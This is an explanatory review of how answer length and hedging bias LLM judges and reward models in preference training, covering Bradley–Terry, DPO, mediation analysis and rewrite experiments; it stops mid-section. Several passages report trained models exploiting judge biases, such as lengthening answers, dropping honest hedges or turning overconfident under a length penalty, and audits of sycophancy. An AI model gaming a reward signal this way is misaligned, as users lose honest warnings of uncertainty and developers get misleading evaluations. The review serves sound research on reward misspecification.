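# Length and hedging as confounds in LLM-judged preference data

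## How judged preference data trains a model, and where length and hedging enter

In preference training, developers take two answers to the same prompt, record which is better, and adjust the language model to make the better answer more likely and the other less likely. People made the comparisons in early systems, but many developers now use a second language model, which costs far less. Either way, the data records only which answer was preferred, not why. Two answers usually differ in many ways, so if the preferred one is also longer or more cautiously worded, the model can learn to write longer or more cautious answers instead of learning what the developer intended.

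Suppose a developer wants a model to be more candid about the risks of a user's plan. A user writes that she is leaving her job to put $60,000 of savings into a café, and the model generates two answers. The first, at 60 words, congratulates her and recommends a business plan. The second, at 160 words, says that the money would cover roughly five months of rent and wages, that the lease would leave her personally liable, and that the figures might be off because the model cannot know her local market. The developer asks another language model which answer is more candid about the risks, and it picks the second.

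Candour here is the *target trait*, the property the developer wants training to change. The large language model (LLM) that chose between the two answers is an *LLM judge*, and the answers, now marked chosen and rejected, form a *preference pair*. The chosen answer is more candid, but it is also 100 words longer and it hedges.

LLM judges are widely used in model development. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, describes them scoring benchmark answers, classifying content in live products and standing in for people in the loops that train new models. When the researchers repeated questions to nine models, added random characters to the instructions, or swapped the order of two arguments, verdicts changed 2–9% of the time on items selected because judges tend to be unsure about them. Random changes like these add noise to a dataset without biasing it, but a consistent preference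 for long answers introduces a bias that collecting more pairs will not average away.

### From a verdict to a trained model

To learn from verdicts, a training method needs some link between "this answer won" and a number. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

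Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is a score for answer $y$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The left side is the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$, which depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

A *reward model* learns from preference pairs to score answers. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, training adjusts the model's weights $\phi$ to lower the average of $-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$ over all pairs, where $r_\phi$ is the model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This pushes chosen scores above rejected ones. A second stage trains the language model to write answers that score highly, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting version.

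A toy example shows how style gets into a reward model's scores. Suppose the score is $a$ times candour plus $b$ times length in hundreds of words, and the chosen answer in every pair is one point more candid and 100 words longer than the rejected one. The score difference is then always $a+b$, so a model that rewards only candour ($a=2$, $b=0$) fits the data as well as one that rewards only length ($a=0$, $b=2$). More pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. This is an example of a known property of preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) states that many reward functions explain the same comparisons, whatever the sample size. In real datasets, some candid answers are short, and these exceptions provide most of the information about whether the judge was responding to candour or length.

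Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model can play that part itself, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

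Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before training, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference. The score of answer $y$ is $s_\theta(x,y)$, so this is Bradley–Terry again, with scores computed from the model's own probabilities. At the start, the two models give the same probabilities, so both scores are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training makes the café warning $e$ (about 2.7) times more likely and the congratulations $e$ times less likely, the score difference is 0.2 and the loss is about 0.60.

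The verdict enters this formula only by determining which answer is $y_w$, and no term represents candour. The loss also depends directly on length, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes).

### Three places where style gets in

*Style* covers features of form, such as length, lists, headings, tone and hedging, rather than what an answer claims. The first way it can affect training is through the labels. The developer asked the judge about candour, but the judge may have picked the café warning partly because 160 words looked like more effort than 60. A careful instruction reduces this problem, but the label alone doesn't show whether the problem is gone.

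Training can enlarge a length imbalance that looks harmless in the data. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) examined two older, human-labeled datasets in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a gap of about 5%. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. A small model trained on these pairs with ordinary DPO wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths it had seen.

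In the final evaluation, a judge compares the trained model's answers with another model's, and the developer reports a *win rate*, the share of comparisons that the trained model wins. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that preference models are used both to supply the reward in training and to judge answers in evaluation. If the café developer uses one judge for both, any bias it has toward long answers first shapes the model and then raises the model's win rate. Park and colleagues evaluated with GPT-4, which they acknowledge also has a length bias.

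Controlling for length and hedging at one of these places does not control for them at the other two. For example, if a developer rebuilds the training pairs so that both answers match in length and hedging, the labels no longer favour long answers. But this does not limit the length of the trained model's answers, and if they get longer, an evaluation judge that favours length will rate them as more candid.

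Another option is to penalise length during training, but this leaves the labels unchanged, and they still favour hedged answers. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted a fixed amount of reward for every 100 tokens. Answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and got more open-ended factual questions wrong. Neither of these side effects appeared in the runs without the penalty. Their interpretation is that, with length penalised, training pushed the model towards another feature that the reward model scored highly, expressed confidence. This would be a problem for a candour project, because the shorter answers would also express less honest doubt.

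The developer could instead correct the evaluation, for instance by using a regression to predict the win rate if responses were equally long. This changes the reported win rate but leaves the model as long-winded as before. If the regression includes only length, hedging can still affect the result.

### Hedging, vagueness, caveats and refusals

Length is easy to count. Hedging is not, partly because people use the word for several things.

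*Hedging* is wording that marks a claim as uncertain or qualified, as in saying the café "might" run out of money by spring. A *caveat* is an added condition or limit, and it can be stated firmly, as in "these figures assume a rent of 4,000 dollars". *Vagueness*, in the sense Bharadwaj and colleagues use, means making many unspecific claims instead of a few specific ones. One example is the café answer that there are financial, legal and personal factors to weigh. A *refusal* declines to do what the user asked.

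Hedging is different from vagueness, and an answer can easily have one without the other. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) gives two example answers about afternoon headaches. The first often uses "might", "could" and "generally", but it names two possible causes, caffeine withdrawal and eye strain. The second is warm and barely hedged, but it names no cause.

The easiest way to measure hedging is to count words from a list. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) counts modals such as "might", "perhaps" and "arguably" separately from phrases such as "I think" and "unclear", then divides by the length of the text. It treats its modal rate as an upper bound because the count also includes "may" as permission and "could" as ability. The result also depends on which terms are on the list. For *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging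 Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), researchers merged two earlier hedging lists into one of 536 terms and had three reviewers sort them. The reviewers marked more than a quarter of the terms as not signalling doubt, with 46 pushing towards certainty, such as "definitely", and 104 neutral, such as "atypical".

Comparing hedge counts without dividing by length can be misleading. In one of Puri and Prakash's training sets, which rewards politeness, the chosen answers average 6.05 hedge words and the rejected ones 4.43, or 37% more. The chosen answers are also 29% longer. Per 100 tokens, the averages are about 4.4 and 4.1, so most of the difference in hedge counts comes from length.

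Counting words from a list also doesn't measure how strongly a sentence expresses doubt. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) collected human ratings, from 0 to 100, of how confident a sentence sounds. A sentence whose speaker "cannot confirm" a date averaged 35, while one that began "If I recall correctly, it might have been" averaged 55. The first sentence contains no modal of doubt, such as "might", so a count of such words would wrongly rank it as the less doubtful of the two.

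Trained classifiers and scorers are meant to fix this. The same paper trains a model to map wording to a confidence score, and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses three small language models to rate sentences built around each hedging phrase, with up to 180 ratings per phrase. These methods measure how strongly a sentence expresses doubt but not whether the doubt is warranted, since "might" reads the same even when the user has already supplied the missing fact. Human raters also disagree, and their five scores for the "cannot confirm" sentence ranged from 25 to 45.

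There is no obvious list of words for detecting vagueness, so Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o answer yes or no to whether each answer contained specific material and whether it contained vague material. These labels don't record how specific or vague each answer was. The labelling prompt also identifies which answer was chosen and which was rejected, and this could bias the labels.

The remaining method is to have a second judge score hedging on a written scale. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 4, with examples, and instructs the judge to give no credit for filler that doesn't really limit certainty. This handles context better than a list can. But its examples of hedging include "often" and "most", which can be used to report evidence rather than express doubt, as in "most cafés on this street closed within two years".

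Scales also combine different behaviors into one score. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), a single criterion covers whether an answer acknowledges the other side through qualifications, caveats or uncertainty, while refusals get a separate score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, used as alternative graders, produced scores that correlated at 0.76 on the combined criterion and 0.82 on refusals. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one answer looked helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. A search for explicit refusals would probably miss such an answer too.

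### Confounds, mediators and the surviving share

A *confound* is a feature that varies along with the target trait and could produce the measured effect by itself. In the café data, candid answers tend to be long and long answers tend to win, so length alone might explain every verdict in favour of candour. Statisticians often use the term more strictly. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) defines a confounder as a common cause of the exposure and the outcome. For example, if some of the prompts that generated the answers included an instruction to "be thorough", that instruction would make those answers both franker and longer.

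A *mediator* is a variable on the causal path between a cause and its effect. Once the developer has trained the model, the question becomes whether this training raised the win rate, and how, rather than whether candour wins verdicts. If training made the answers longer and the judge preferred them longer, then part of the training's effect came through length. Word count, which was a confound in the training pairs, is now a mediator. Schuler and colleagues warn that statistical analysis generally cannot tell whether a variable is a confound or a mediator. The researcher has to decide from knowledge of how the data arose. The distinction matters because a mediator's contribution is a real effect of the training, wanted or not, while counting a confound's contribution as an effect mistakes what caused the result.

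The *surviving share* is the effect measured with a control divided by the effect measured without it. Suppose the café model wins 65% of comparisons against its untrained version, and a regression puts the figure at 59% for answers of equal length. An even contest is 50%, so

$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{59-50}{65-50} = 0.6$$

*Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), a study of empathy in language models, reports that removing an internal direction linked to empathy from Gemma, an open Google model, lowered a GPT-4o judge's score for cognitive empathy by 0.40 points. The edited model also wrote shorter answers, and the judge gave about 0.0067 points more for each extra word. With length and prompt held fixed, the drop was 0.13, about a third of the original, and its confidence interval, from a drop of 0.35 to a rise of 0.08, includes zero. The same adjustment reduced the drop in affective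 empathy from 0.24 to 0.003. The study based its main claim on a separate classifier that did not reward length.

The missing 0.4 in the café example is the part that length explains only if exposure and mediator do not interact and nothing else affects both mediator and outcome, the conditions that *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* sets for this subtraction. Neither condition is safe to assume here. An extra 100 words may help a candid answer, which has risks to explain, but only pad a flattering one. The share would then depend on the length at which the analyst compares them. The share can also fall below 0 or above 1. In genetics, *Mediation Analysis Demonstrates That Trans-eQTLs Are Often Explained by Cis-Mediation* reports estimates of the complementary quantity, the mediated fraction, that are below zero and occasionally above one, and gives hidden common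 causes of mediator and outcome as a possible source.

A low surviving share can also mean that the control removed some of the trait. A candid answer about the café is longer because it mentions the lease and the five months of money, and cutting it to 60 words would probably drop a risk. Some of the hedging is also part of being candid, since the model has no information about the local market and an answer that hid this would be less candid. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* goes further and scores hedging as a virtue in its own right.

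*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how hard it can be to separate length from quality. Its researchers generated outputs at three intended levels of quality, and in 99.3% of the human comparisons the better output was also the longer one. People preferred it 66.9% of the time. The researchers then had annotators judge pairs again with the lengths reversed, but concluded that they still could not isolate a bias towards length, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and rewriting to a word count may change quality. A developer who controls for length therefore has to decide beforehand which words are part of the trait, because a word count treats the sentence about personal liability, which is part of it, the same as a third reminder that every business is different, which is not.

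## Correlations of length and hedging with preference labels

The simplest test for a length effect is to compare the word counts of chosen and rejected answers in preference pairs that people or models have already labelled. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) did this in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* for 14 commonly used preference datasets on Hugging Face, and found that chosen answers were generally longer. They compared raw lengths without adjusting for which model wrote an answer or how good it was. They attribute the pattern to annotators who prefer detailed answers, and argue that reward models then learn to reward length itself.

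They tested the second step on ten widely used reward models, using GPT-4 answers written under an ordinary instruction, one asking for brevity and one asking for full detail. All ten models scored the detailed answers highest on average and the concise ones lowest, with averages across the models of 4.09 for detailed, 3.23 for ordinary and 1.16 for concise answers. Reward models do not share a scale, so these averages mean little by themselves, but all ten models are unlikely to have produced the same order by chance. Going from ordinary to concise also lowered the average score by more than twice as much as going from ordinary to detailed raised it. These reward models seem to have penalized short answers more than they rewarded long ones, although that depends on how many words each instruction added or removed.

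### Length in medical comparisons

LLM judges released since then show the same tendency. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a clinical question-answering service. The models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The same models then judged the answers. For each question, every judge saw all eight answers in random order, without the writers' names, scored them on five criteria and ranked them. In a second task, the eight models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, with a ninth model as the patient, and the judges ranked the consultations at four lengths.

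The study is mainly about self-preference. On the physicians' questions, judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The length estimates are at least as large.

| What the judges ranked | Places gained when length doubles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to physicians' questions | 1.31 | 1.20 to 1.43 |
| Consultations, 2 turns | 1.66 | 1.39 to 1.93 |
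| Consultations, 4 turns | 2.83 | 2.53 to 3.13 |
| Consultations, 6 turns | 3.00 | 2.69 to 3.30 |
| Consultations, 8 turns | 2.70 | 2.36 to 3.04 |

These figures compare answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list. The adjustment for model matters because a stronger model may also write longer answers. The adjusted estimate therefore depends on whether a model such as Claude Opus 5 ranked higher on questions where it wrote more than usual relative to its competitors. Because doubling an answer's length is a large change, the effect of a smaller one is also useful. If rank improves linearly with the logarithm of length, as a per-doubling figure assumes, an answer that is 10% longer gains about 0.18 places on the physicians' questions and 0.41 in the six-turn consultations.

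The figures do not adjust for the quality of each answer. A model may write more on a question because it knows more about it. Completeness was also one of the five criteria, which gives judges a legitimate reason to favour longer answers. This is probably not the main explanation, because the judges still put 91.5% of pairs in the same order when the researchers removed all five criteria for a sample of 100 questions. But physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so there is no independent measure of whether the longer ones were medically better. Ansari and colleagues leave open whether judges were rewarding added detail, padding or both.

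Clinicians also tend to pick the longer answer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 blinded votes by more than 700 clinicians, each vote a choice between two answers from a pool of 13 models. Winning answers were longer than losing ones, again in an unadjusted comparison. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, so their votes can be compared with how safe they thought each answer was.

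The paper's title is fair, but clinicians rarely voted against their own safety ratings. In about 5,160 votes with ratings for both answers, they chose the answer they had rated as less accurate 2.1% of the time and the one they had rated as more harmful 4.0% of the time. Ties were far more common, with equal accuracy ratings in about 37% of votes and equal harmlessness ratings in 42%. A tied rating could not have decided the vote, so length could have had a lot of influence in those cases without overriding a safety judgement.

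In the same data, longer answers tended to win votes, yet clinicians gave a failing harmlessness rating to 49.7% of long answers and only 22.6% of short ones. Both can be true because a vote compares two answers to the same case, while a failure rate pools answers to different cases. Difficult cases may well lead to both longer answers and more errors, which would fit the higher failure rate on longer case descriptions (36.9% against 22.0%). Correlating length with quality across a whole dataset, without comparing answers to the same prompt, could therefore give the wrong sign.

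### When the correlation changes sign

Even within one dataset, length can correlate with higher scores on some prompts and lower scores on others. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited eight variants of Google's Gemini for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It used 350 prompts, in seven categories, meant to draw out flattery or agreement. The length analysis used a sample of 1,200 answers, which four LLM judges had rated for sycophancy from 1 to 5. The judges scored single answers rather than comparing pairs, and a high score is bad, but the same difficulty arises whenever a developer asks a judge to rate a trait.

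Across the sample, the rank correlation between length and sycophancy, which measures how closely the two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was +0.178. The correlation varied widely by category. It was +0.548 where users claimed expertise to push a false statement, +0.510 where they wanted help with something unethical, and −0.163 where they demanded praise for their intellect or abilities.

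Keough suggests that judges may give longer answers higher sycophancy scores because of their length, or that longer answers may contain more flattery, since praise adds words. The category with a negative correlation is some evidence against the first explanation, because a judge responding only to length would produce a positive correlation in every category. The most sycophantic answers in that category were short and effusive.

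This rules out a judge that responds only to length, but not one with a moderate length bias. If a user insists that he is a genius, agreeing takes a sentence and disagreeing tactfully takes a paragraph, so the content would produce a negative correlation that a length bias could only partly offset. The sample also mixes answers written under three system prompts: one with no guardrail, one with a short order to challenge false premises, and one that required written reasoning before the answer. These instructions could also change length and sycophancy together, and splitting the data by category doesn't remove that effect.

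A similar reversal appears in the medical data. Judges showed less self-preference towards answers that were longer than usual for the model on the physicians' questions, but more in the consultations. A length correction estimated on one mix of prompts therefore may not fit another. In the café example, a correction learned from requests for business plans might be wrong for users who only want praise for their plan.

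### Hedging, caution and refusals

There is much less evidence on hedging than on length. There are counts of length across many datasets and tens of thousands of votes, and several agree in direction. Most of the relevant studies on hedging count something related, such as safety warnings or refusals, and few compare counts of words like "might" and "perhaps" with preference labels. Puri and Prakash do, but their hedge counts mostly reflect length. Bharadwaj and colleagues count vagueness in the Skywork training data.

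The most detailed evidence on human ratings comes from Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people put their own questions to up to four models at a time and rated each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 ratings of 21 models. It compares answers to the same prompt, adjusts for the model and the display position, and estimates 12 text features together. These are some of the results, in rating points for an increase of one standard deviation in the feature:

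| Feature of the answer | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusal or "as an AI" language | −2.14 |

Length was the strongest of the 12 features, but together they explained only a modest part of the ratings. Model and position alone accounted for 19.5% of the variation among answers to the same prompt, and adding all 12 features raised this to 25.6%. When people later compared two samples from the same model, weights estimated on the first round predicted the preferred one 54.8% of the time, not far above chance. The answers were also short by current standards, with a median of 57 words, and readers may welcome an extra 50 words at that length but find them tiresome in an 800-word answer.

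For caution phrases the estimate is close to zero and fairly precise, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to +0.4 points. This does not establish that people are indifferent to hedging, because the phrases on the list are mostly warnings, such as "seek professional help" and "it is important to note", along with single words such as "risk" and "dangerous". The count would include an answer that flatly calls the café lease a risk but miss one that says the café "might perhaps" struggle. Raters also did not judge answers with more of these phrases to be safer, so the count may be a poor measure even of caution.

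People marked down answers that refused or began with a disclaimer about being an AI, but were indifferent to warnings. A single "hedging" score that combined warnings with refusals and disclaimers would show a penalty without showing which of them caused it.

Clinicians' ratings also provide indirect evidence. Elhassan and colleagues had ratings of how well each answer managed uncertainty for 3,807 votes. Clinicians voted for the answer they had rated higher on this measure in about 55% of votes and for the lower-rated answer in 4%. This suggests that experts do not penalize answers for expressing doubt when they handle it well. But the same person gave both the vote and the ratings, and someone who likes an answer may rate it generously on everything.

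In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), the closest study for LLM judges, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith collected verdicts from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs of answers that people had already labelled. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, rather than choosing features in advance. Another model then described each difference in words. They estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of winning, adjusting for the gap in word count.

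One of these differences separated answers about concrete structures and measurable processes from answers that embraced flexibility and uncertainty. All three LLM judges favoured the concrete answers, while people leaned towards the flexible ones. This is consistent with LLM judges penalising doubt more than people do, but the difference concerns what an answer is about, and an answer can advise embracing uncertainty in life with complete confidence. The researchers had also removed prompts with a verifiable answer, where hedging about a fact would matter most.

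Wedgwood and colleagues also report a disagreement about length. On Reddit questions about academic life, users tended to prefer shorter, less formal comments, while GPT-5.1 favoured longer, more formal ones. But GPT-5.1 agreed with the Reddit labels only about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected from random choices. Either the two have nearly opposite preferences or some labels are reversed, and it would be good to rule out reversed labels before concluding that their preferences differ.

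Experiments with answers written to test hedging give more direct evidence that judges penalize it. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), for instance, seven language models scored hedged job-interview answers 0.41 to 1.30 points lower than confident ones. Because the contrast was constructed, this result doesn't show how often hedging decides the labels in an ordinary dataset.

### Why a count is hard to interpret

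Hedged answers could usually lose in a large preference dataset even if the judge is indifferent to hedging, because they may be wrong more often. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that when models hedged without being asked to, their answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. If we pair one answer of each kind and assume that their errors are independent, only the unhedged answer is right in about 38% of pairs (0.64 × 0.598), and only the hedged answer is right in about 14% (0.36 × 0.402). A judge that considered only correctness would therefore choose the unhedged answer in about 73% of the pairs where exactly one answer is right.

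The independence assumption is generous, since two answers to the same hard question are likely to both be wrong, but the direction should hold. A model trained on such labels could still learn to drop its hedges without making fewer mistakes, because the labels favor confident answers. Users would then lose a warning sign, although it was already a weak one, since 75.3% of wrong answers in the same study contained no hedge.

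Length has the same problem, because longer answers may contain more information. Hu and colleagues call length a surface factor and argue that judges respond to the amount of information instead. In their tests, pasting the same answer three times lowered its win rate, so extra words alone did not make judges prefer it. But their measure of information rises with word count, so it can't easily show whether the extra words were useful. Some people also want longer answers. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues detected requests for more length or detail from 24% of participants and requests for shorter answers from 7%, and those who asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length in their ratings.

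The other difficulty is that stylistic features correlate with each other and with quality. Elhassan and colleagues predicted the clinical votes from two groups of features and measured the fit with a pseudo-$R^2$, where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. Ratings of accuracy and harmlessness alone gave 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness gave 0.588, which the researchers describe as surface features outweighing safety. But all the features together reached only 0.731. Adding the surface group and refusals to the safety ratings improved the fit by 0.18, and adding safety and refusals to the surface group improved it by 0.14. The two groups overlap in most of what they predict, so the data give little evidence about which one influenced the clinicians. Completeness is also hardly a surface feature in medicine, and the analysis gives no separate figure for length.

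A near-zero correlation can also be misleading. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), sentiment and politeness markers had correlations of 0.017 and −0.007 with whether an answer was chosen. The paper cautions that features that look weak alone can still improve predictions when combined. Hedging could easily have a near-zero correlation overall and still affect preferences, if judges reward it on open questions and penalise it on factual ones.

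## Rewriting experiments on judges and reward models

In a labelled dataset, long or hedged answers differ in many other ways from the answers they are compared with. An experimenter can avoid this problem by rewriting an answer so that only one feature changes, then checking whether the verdict changes too. In the café example, she could put "I'm not certain, but" in front of the sentence about five months of rent and change nothing else. The two versions form a *counterfactual pair*. If the judge scores the hedged version lower, the prompt, the writer and the facts cannot explain the difference, because they are the same in both.

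Rewriting experiments depend on changing only one property of a response. This is easy when inserting a short phrase but hard when changing length, because extra words also add content.

### Why RATE rewrites twice

Experimenters usually have a language model do the rewriting, and it also introduces unintended changes, such as stock phrases or tidier grammar. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for extra length and subtracts 0.8 for the rewriter's phrasing. A longer rewrite then scores 0.3 points lower than the short original, and we wrongly conclude that the reward model penalizes length.

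RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) deals with this by rewriting twice. Reber and colleagues developed the protocol, and Bharadwaj and colleagues adopt it. The rewriter lengthens the original, then shortens the result. The experimenter discards the original and compares the two rewrites. Both carry the 0.8-point penalty, so it cancels and the comparison gives the correct 0.5.

The cancellation is exact only if a second rewrite adds no further artifacts. RATE also can't remove changes that accompany the feature being tested. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' length example, the short answer states that exercise improves cardiovascular health. The long one states that people who exercise for at least 30 minutes a day "may experience" better cardiovascular function, and it mentions cortisol. The longer rewrite has therefore also added a hedge, a specific figure and a technical term.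 A second rewrite that shortens the answer will probably remove these, so the comparison still attributes their effect to length.

### Hedged answers to factual questions

Hedging suits this method better than length does, because a few words can express doubt without altering the claim. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on a benchmark called EMBER. GPT-4o inserted common expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", or of certainty, such as "very confidently", into existing answers, and people checked that the results read naturally.

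The benchmark has two formats. In question answering (2,000 items), the judge receives a question, a reference answer and one candidate answer, and labels the candidate correct or incorrect. In pairwise choice (823 items), it receives an instruction with one correct and one incorrect answer and must pick the correct one. Results for each pair are averaged over both answer orders.

Besides accuracy, they report a *verdict switch rate*, the share of items on which the added phrase changed the verdict in either direction. The two measures can differ a lot. When both answers in a pair contained a hedge, Llama-3-8B changed 10.1% of its verdicts from right to wrong and 12.0% from wrong to right. Its switch rate was therefore 22.1%, but its accuracy rose by only 1.9 points.

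The table gives accuracy in per cent. The question-answering columns cover correct answers written by GPT-4.

| Judge | Question answering, no hedge | Question answering, hedged | Pairwise, no hedges | Pairwise, correct answer hedged | Pairwise, both hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 77.0 | 46.8 | 78.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 72.0 | 87.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 58.0 | 81.0 |
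| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 86.3 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 | 93.1 |

The most dramatic result is that hedging cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy on correct answers from 95.0% to 47.8%. But its accuracy on GPT-4's wrong answers rose from 46.8% to 87.2%. That means it accepted 13% of the wrong answers when they were hedged, down from 53%, so the gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers shrank only from 42 points to 35. Hedging seems mostly to have made the judge less willing to call any answer correct, with a smaller loss in its ability to tell right from wrong.

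Llama-3-70B lost 3.0 points in question answering but 16.5 in pairwise choice. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, losing 19.0 points in question answering and 5.0 in pairwise choice. A judge that passes a hedging test in one format can therefore fail it in the other, and preference data usually comes from pairwise choices.

The penalty can also be large enough to reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time when no phrases were added to either model's answers. When hedges were added to GPT-4o's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%. Both answers, one or neither could be correct in this test, so the judge often could not choose between them based on correctness.

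When both answers contained hedges, each judge's accuracy returned to within four points of its accuracy without hedges. This is encouraging for developers who want to match the two answers in a preference pair on hedging. Individual verdicts still changed (the switch rate was 22.1%), but not consistently in one direction.

Some of the hedging penalty may be due to awkward wording. Adding expressions of certainty to the correct answer also lowered pairwise accuracy, by 9.6 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.4 for GPT-4o, and some of these additions were awkward. In one published example, 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as" 5,000 milliseconds. If we treat the certainty phrases as a rough control, clumsy insertion could account for about half of the hedging penalty for GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, and about a third for Llama-3-8B. The control is imperfect because judges may also penalize emphatic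 certainty.

Nine people judged the same 100 answers in the question-answering format, three seeing the plain versions, three the versions with expressions of certainty, and three the hedged versions. Their accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0% respectively. People clearly did not react as Llama-3-8B or GPT-4o did. But with about 300 judgements per condition, a difference of three or four points could easily go undetected. The figures also seem to pool correct and incorrect answers. A general reluctance to accept hedged answers would lower accuracy on the correct ones and raise it on the incorrect ones, so the effects would partly cancel out. People may therefore have been no more robust than Llama-3-70B was in this format.

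Reward models from 2025 and earlier also penalise hedging. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from Skywork's second series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa. The questions came from four datasets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer began with "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

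The researchers argue that a reward model capable at a task should rank the four answers in this order: correct and direct, correct and hedged, wrong and hedged, wrong and direct. The models did not follow this order, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not. The falls were 27.1 points for Skywork's Llama-based 8B model, 23.1 and 30.6 for its two Qwen-based models, 22.6 for the Allen Institute's model and 9.4 for the DeBERTa model. The DeBERTa model's smaller fall overstates its robustness, because its accuracy was close to chance even without hedges and had little room to fall.

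The Skywork Llama model led RewardBench 2, a major reward-model leaderboard, when it was tested. Averaged over the four datasets, it scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only about 46% of the time. It favored directness almost equally whether or not it could answer the question. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored the direct version of a correct answer higher 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and 98.6% when it had not.

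A policy trained against such a reward model earns higher reward by dropping hedges, regardless of how likely its answer is to be correct. However, these tests used one fixed prefix, and a more natural hedge might reduce the score less.

### Vague answers, and why judges can like them

Bharadwaj and colleagues found what seems to be the opposite preference. They tested length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using RATE to build 100 pairs for each feature. GPT-4o wrote and rewrote the answers. The prompts for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Sycophancy prompts stated an opinion, and vagueness prompts asked about research on language processing. Four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference pairs from Skywork, scored the answers, and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude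 3.7 Sonnet) compared them.

The study reports two measures. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the model chooses the version with more of the feature. *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the majority choice of three people. A model can have the same skew as people and still differ from them on many pairs. For example, if people and the model each choose the flattering answer in 50 of 100 pairs, their skew is identical, but miscalibration could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

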